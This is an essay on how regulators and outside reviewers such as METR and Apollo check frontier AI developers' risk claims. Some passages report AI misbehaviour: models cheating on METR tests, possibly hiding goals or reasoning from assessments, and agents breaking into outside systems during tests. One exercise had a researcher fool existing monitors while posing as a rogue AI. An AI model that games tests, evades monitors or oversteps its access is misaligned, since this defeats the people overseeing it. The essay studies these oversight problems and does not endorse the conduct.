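EU law requires the developer of a very capable model to assess and reduce the model's most serious risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Under the code, the developer defines levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, leaves a margin for error and determines whether to proceed. The developer reports its reasoning to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The code also normally calls for independent outside evaluators, but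 it allows exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough.

OpenAI interprets this as a duty to document why a model's risks are acceptable and to identify foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. Identifying these conditions is especially useful. For example, if a company accepts a risk because only approved customers can use a model, a regulator knows to reassess that risk if someone steals a copy.

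The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the EU's AI rules. But it doesn't approve each model in advance, so it can usually overrule a company's decision to release a model only after the release. This works better for harms that start small than for a sudden catastrophe.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessment and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. The act itself doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or require an outside audit. An earlier California bill would have required an outside audit every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

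The legal definitions of serious harm also cover much smaller events than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. To meet its legal duties, OpenAI considers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Under the framework, harm is severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the legal threshold but not the framework's.

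State officials can also sue after something has gone wrong, as California did with OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a court can make a company hand over evidence that it would not have shown an evaluator it worked with voluntarily.

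### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Under the accord, outsiders help check a company's controls, but the company decides whether to release a system.

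OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and linked them to its commitments under the accord. ITPro describes what each will examine.

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Model behaviour and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them |
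| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models behave as intended |

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
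- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These are much like the subclaims in a safety case, and they depend on one another. For instance, if a model could hide its reasoning, finding no attempts in the company's internal records would be much weaker evidence. Apollo's people can look for that kind of weakness in ways that a reader of the finished report can't.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information from them, but it cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This is a fairly good compromise for protecting secrets, but it is less useful for informal warnings, because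 Apollo may have no document to confirm an engineer's unease about a rushed test.

Critics think OpenAI has given the assessors less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

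OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Beginning with a trial is fair. thezvi welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but argued that the programme didn't fulfil the pledge. The restriction on conversations is a serious weakness, though. The Starliner investigators learned about the yelling in meetings from witnesses, and an OpenAI employee may be less willing to describe something similar if the company has to know about the conversation first.

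One way to compare such arrangements would be to grade them. AVERI, an auditing institute that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Before relying on a result, a reader could then see how much the assessor had been able to check. None of the four assessors at OpenAI has a vote on whether to release a model.

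### Developers as judges of their own standards

The main objection to all this is that developers choose the standard they have to meet. A company typically decides which dangers to track, where the thresholds are, which tests count and how much remaining risk is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by ailabwatch, argues that OpenAI generally doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It is hard for a company to break a promise to minimise risk "sufficiently" when it also decides what counts as sufficient.

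Developers publish their capability thresholds beforehand, so anyone can notice if they ignore them. OpenAI had defined a Critical cyber model more than a year before Astra, and applying the definition led to delays and public scrutiny that it could have avoided by keeping quiet. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation also sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares the results with them. OpenAI left much of its judgement about acceptable risk until it had seen the results.

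California's law strengthens this reply by requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it also gives them a reason to write vaguely. A company that promises to keep successful attacks below 1 in 1,000 could be sued if the rate reaches 2 in 1,000. It would face much less legal risk if it promised only "appropriate" safeguards. A regulator could remove that incentive by requiring every developer to state a number or explain why it can't.

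Developers also know their systems best, which is a good reason for them to design tests and explain the results. But as with the engineers in Stoto's gas-terminal study, this knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk the public should bear. Outside assessment only partly solves this problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes it as confirming or adding evidence to safety claims, but an assessor may confirm every claim and still think the company has claimed too little.

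OpenAI's leaders have since accepted part of the objection. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities keep appearing, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

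According to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), by 1 December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed a limit, and society should decide how far to go. Altman and Brockman argue that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models that autumn without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards.

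The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It also relies partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated the scores it published for its own models with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If society set a limit based on perplexity, it would have to rely on the company to report whether a model had crossed it.

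## How outside reviewers grade AI developers' risk reports

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the dangers of its models since 2025. Anthropic decides whether to release a model, while METR judges the evidence and reasoning behind the company's safety claims. Unlike the Yucca Mountain board, METR publishes a rating for each main claim, so readers can see which parts of an argument it considers weak.

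### Three ratings for every claim

METR set out its method in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its reviewers rate each major claim on three points:

- *Adequacy of information:* whether the developer explains its evidence clearly or leaves gaps that it could easily fill.
- *Analytical rigour:* whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the developer is realistic about how strong the evidence is.
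- *Agreement:* whether METR thinks there is strong evidence for the claim, in the report or elsewhere.

METR can agree with a developer's claim even if the developer has argued for it badly, because METR may have better evidence of its own.

The reviewers also list individual problems and grade each one by its effect on the report's main conclusion.

| Severity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the main conclusion |
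| Significant | Creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the main conclusion |
| Critical | Likely to affect the main conclusion |

A bad mistake in an unimportant argument can therefore count as minor. METR will hardly ever find a critical issue in a report whose conclusion it accepts, so reporting that there are no critical issues adds little once METR has said it agrees. METR gives no rule for how many significant issues together amount to a critical one.

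If Anthropic removes information from the public version, METR also comments on how much the company removed, whether the stated reasons are good, whether the company has balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affects any of METR's disagreements.

### Claude Opus 4 in October 2025

The first report METR reviewed this way, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, would contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models Anthropic had released by summer 2025. It based this conclusion on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and that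 it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

METR agreed with the first claim, mostly agreed with the other two, and agreed that the overall risk was very low. Its main objection concerned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning on hard problems, and developers read this text for signs of bad intentions. METR thought Opus 4 could have picked up simple bad habits that never appeared in the text, but considered this unlikely, and not very dangerous in a model with such limited abilities.

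Anthropic sent METR a draft in August and revised it as the reviewers commented. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, a few of them new. A list can get shorter because the developer supplied better evidence, explained itself more clearly, or claimed less.

One important correction began when METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could make the reasoning look more innocent than it was. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic might not have looked again if METR hadn't asked, and METR could not have found this out alone.

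### Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, and this time concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed with the conclusion but were less satisfied with the argument for it.

| | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the main conclusion | Agree | Agree |
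| Reasoning behind the main conclusion | Non-critical issues | Significant issues |
| Routes to catastrophe that METR fully agreed added little risk | 9 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| General claims METR fully agreed with | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| General claims METR was uncertain about | None | 1 |

The apparent decline in the second row is mostly the result of METR renaming the rating. In both years the rating meant there was at least one significant issue that didn't overturn the conclusion, so the other rows are more informative. METR only "mostly" agreed about three of the eight routes because Anthropic's case on them relied on an assessment of the model's behaviour that METR didn't think was sensitive enough.

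METR fully agreed that the assessment had found no evidence of bad goals in Opus 4.6. It was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The second claim is more important, because finding no evidence is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them.

METR gave two main reasons for its doubt. Anthropic had not investigated deeply enough whether Opus 4.6 could tell when it was being tested and behaved differently as a result. Outside testers had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's tests and the previous model in five, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. None of this misbehaviour was severe, but it suggested the assessment could have missed other things.

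METR also wanted Anthropic to state an assumption that its argument depended on, namely that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. In a formal safety case, this assumption would be a side-claim. The Opus 4 report had stated it, but the new report did not.

In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably exaggerated the model's ability to do suspicious tasks unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in the company's other experiments.

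METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. How much this should count depends on how likely that use was to reveal a dangerous fault. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model has such a fault. If several weeks of use would reveal it 80% of the time, the absence of an incident lowers the chance to about 2%. If they would reveal it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. Public use is better evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do than about what it might be hiding, because ordinary use will usually show that a model lacks an ability but may not expose hidden goals.

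METR published two reviews of this report, one of the version it received on 11 February and one of the version Anthropic had revised by 3 March. The revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. This is sensible because the revised report shows what Anthropic could argue with the reviewers' help, and readers also need to know how good the argument was without that help.

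### The right conclusion from inadequate evidence

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. For example, AI systems that could do AI research without people might produce much more dangerous systems before anyone was ready. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence Anthropic presented "inadequate to establish this".

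Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or 1 in 1,000. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

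The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees learned from the title and opening line that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and the main question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees nevertheless gave a more worrying answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the other 11, and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

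METR wrote in its March review that all five had changed their answers. By May it had learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, but METR objected to counting a missing answer as a "no". METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it depended on Anthropic to disclose the mistake.

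METR also had a more basic objection to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction, and this might be just as dangerous. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's original report if it had known only what the report contained. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests showed the model's limits, and because after months of public use nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated some of the problems critical. It rated none of them critical, so a reader who looked only at the severity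 ratings could think the original report contained enough evidence for its conclusion.

METR also said it lacked the expertise to check Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. Other reviewers have started to cover some of those fields. For example, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's judgement about chemical and biological weapons and encourages the company to commission independent risk assessments.

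### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims and lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. It also includes a review by the company's own model, Claude, which can hardly count as independent. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the report.

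METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light and used only the company's internal version of the report. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up the result as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

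The second review, on automated research, drew on a much deeper investigation, in which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying confidential data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

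Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is far more than the measured speed-up, although the two figures measure different things. A programmer might write code 12 times as fast and still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But the gap supports METR's earlier warning against relying on what employees say about AI's effect on their work.

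In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because a warning threshold is useful only if a developer reaches it while the risk is still low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further and said that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

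Anthropic didn't have to accept either view. A few days later it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not trigger the threshold for automated research. thezvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company couldn't say this with confidence after METR's findings. He acknowledges that METR's 1.9 figure is for a different internal model, but considers the two models reasonably close in ability. METR can publish such a disagreement, but it can't make Anthropic apply the threshold.

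### Agreeing that a risk is low

In its reviews, METR agrees that the risk is "low" or "very low", but doesn't call it acceptable or advise Anthropic to release or withhold a model. In 2002, the Yucca Mountain board only graded the support for the Energy Department's estimates, without giving its own view of the risk.

An advantage of METR's approach is that reviewers can report both that a risk is probably low and that the developer hasn't shown this. An executive who read only that the risk is probably low might keep relying on the survey, while one who read only that the developer hasn't shown this might think the model was dangerous.

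However, readers can easily mistake a reviewer's agreement that a risk is very low for approval of the evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that METR's testing was "consistent with" its conclusion about automated research. That phrase would also have described METR's finding about Opus 4.6 a month earlier, when METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but called its evidence inadequate. A developer that cites an outside reviewer should say whether the reviewer agreed with its conclusion and how they rated its evidence.

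Terms like "very low" also leave out the numbers that decision-makers need. Someone could reasonably use "very low" for either a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in a million chance of a disaster that kills a million people, but the first means 1,000 expected deaths and the second means one. "Not negligible" is even less clear, because calling a risk negligible usually means it is small enough to ignore, which is partly a judgement about acceptability.

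METR comes closest to making that judgement in its recommendations. In March 2026 it suggested that Anthropic extend its automatic monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. The test under British safety law would be whether the cost of this change was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. METR did not compare the two, but its recommendation implied that a very low risk might still be worth reducing. It made a more explicit value judgement about redactions, deciding that Anthropic had struck a reasonable balance between commercial secrecy and the public's interest in openness.

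### What reviewers have to take on trust

Much of the evidence is available only from the company under review. During the Opus 4 review, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability and that the company hadn't withheld essential information. METR could not publish the answers. It got permission to check them in private interviews with employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by publication. That person's account didn't differ substantially from the company's.

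One consistent interview is weak evidence, because even if a quarter of the relevant employees knew of a serious problem, a randomly chosen one would have a 75% chance of not knowing. METR also said that it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although it used those estimates to judge the model's abilities. The review could catch honest mistakes, such as the one about pressure on written reasoning, but a company determined to mislead METR could probably have done so.

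Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

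METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the charge. In May 2026, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in a review that Anthropic could have blocked but allowed to be published, which counts in favour of both. But a reviewer can be honest about what it finds and still decide not to press a company for more information, and the public would have no way of knowing.

METR has acknowledged feeling this pressure. It wrote in its next major assessment that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this had affected the terms it offered and some of its decisions.

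### The Frontier Risk Report

That assessment was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not check a company's own argument.

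METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the AI agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially in the coming months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one piece of the evidence, an exercise in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR therefore thought that current models, which do their hardest thinking in writing, would find such a plan very difficult to carry out undetected.

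The companies had no right to approve the public report and saw a draft only a week before publication. But each could withdraw silently at any time until it approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part but left after seeing its private results. This could resemble publication bias in medicine. The problem is less serious for the report's main warning, because companies with good results had little reason to leave. But the report's reassuring finding, that agents couldn't yet make a rogue deployment hard to stop, may not hold for a company that withdrew.

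Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details. METR mentioned these changes only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. These concessions probably helped persuade four rivals to take part, but they also make the report less useful to a regulator who wants to know which company has the weakest safeguards.

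### Redactions and vetoes

The terms varied between assessments. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in July and August 2026 in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The evaluators found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents and gave the company a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

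| METR's publication | The company's powers | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Could redact or block it | Some details in one minor issue |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Could redact or block it | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Could withdraw beforehand or redact confidential information | Some supporting details |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Could redact or block it | Nothing |
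| OpenAI monitoring pilot, October 2026 | Could redact sensitive information | METR can't disclose this |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Could redact confidential information, but METR could say so | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR said in both March and May that it wanted to stop giving companies a general right to block its reviews. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that, under a newer arrangement, six METR staff have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

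Even without the veto, evidence can still be missing from a review. In 2025 and early 2026, METR found the redactions small and mostly reasonable. But in the November study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could share their main conclusions but not most of the evidence that had persuaded them. They listed what they could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

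Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing details of what was speeding up the company's research would give other developers a "roadmap" and increase the risks that worried METR. That is a serious argument, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more for a given redaction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic of rapid AI self-improvement thought too much was missing, and that Cotra, who is much more worried, also wanted far more concrete evidence. Another reviewer with access to the full evidence could check METR's reasoning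 without revealing anything to competitors.

### Reviews that arrive after the release

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have usually appeared too late to affect a release. The public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks when METR reviewed its sabotage risk, and for months when METR reviewed automated research. The August 2026 report covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July, and METR's reviews came out on 20 October and 5 November. By then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. A late review can improve the next report, but people who used the model in the meantime relied on the company's judgement.

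METR's approach is to assess whole companies at regular intervals, as it did for the Frontier Risk Report. A model can do damage inside a company before its release, for example by sabotaging safety research, so regular assessments would catch more of the danger than reviews timed for release, even prompt ones. But if a company trains a new model every two months and METR visits twice a year, most models will come into use between visits. Someone would have to decide which changes are large enough to require an extra review.

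### What the summer's incidents changed

On 30 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet.

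Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk didn't change after these disclosures. The August report had raised it from "very low" to "low", but that report covered events only up to 15 July. METR's October review accepted "low", and Anthropic kept that rating when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. METR's only notable change concerned the threshold for automated research, and it was made because of the pace of Anthropic's work. The October review was also unlikely to show the effect of the incidents, because METR based it entirely on Anthropic's report.

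There are reasonable grounds for keeping the rating. Attacking a target that a model has been told is simulated doesn't show intent to harm anyone, and none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. A rating like "low" also covers a wide range, so Anthropic or METR could have doubled their private estimates without changing it.

But the incidents should have reduced confidence in the absence of known incidents as evidence of safety. In March, METR took reassurance from weeks of public use without a major incident. An early version of the same model had already broken into a real system in January, and apparently nobody had noticed. METR's statement was still accurate because it was about public use. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed the January incident, and the company found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. If serious events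 can go unnoticed for about seven months, the absence of known incidents deserves much less weight. In the earlier example, the chance of discovering a fault would be closer to 20% than to 80%.

METR had anticipated this weakness in October 2025, when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as severe. This is much better evidence than the first search provided. The search also found the four known incidents again, which is a useful check, though a limited one because the company already knew what they looked like. METR had recommended in March that Anthropic use several different AI models for important reviews, since a single model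 might overlook the same thing every time.

METR also complained in March that Anthropic had never specified what kind of misbehaviour, or how much of it, would be incompatible with its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. This makes it hard to say whether the rating should have moved. If Anthropic had written down beforehand that, say, two unauthorised intrusions in a year would raise the rating, the four incidents would have raised it, or the company would have had to explain publicly why they didn't count.
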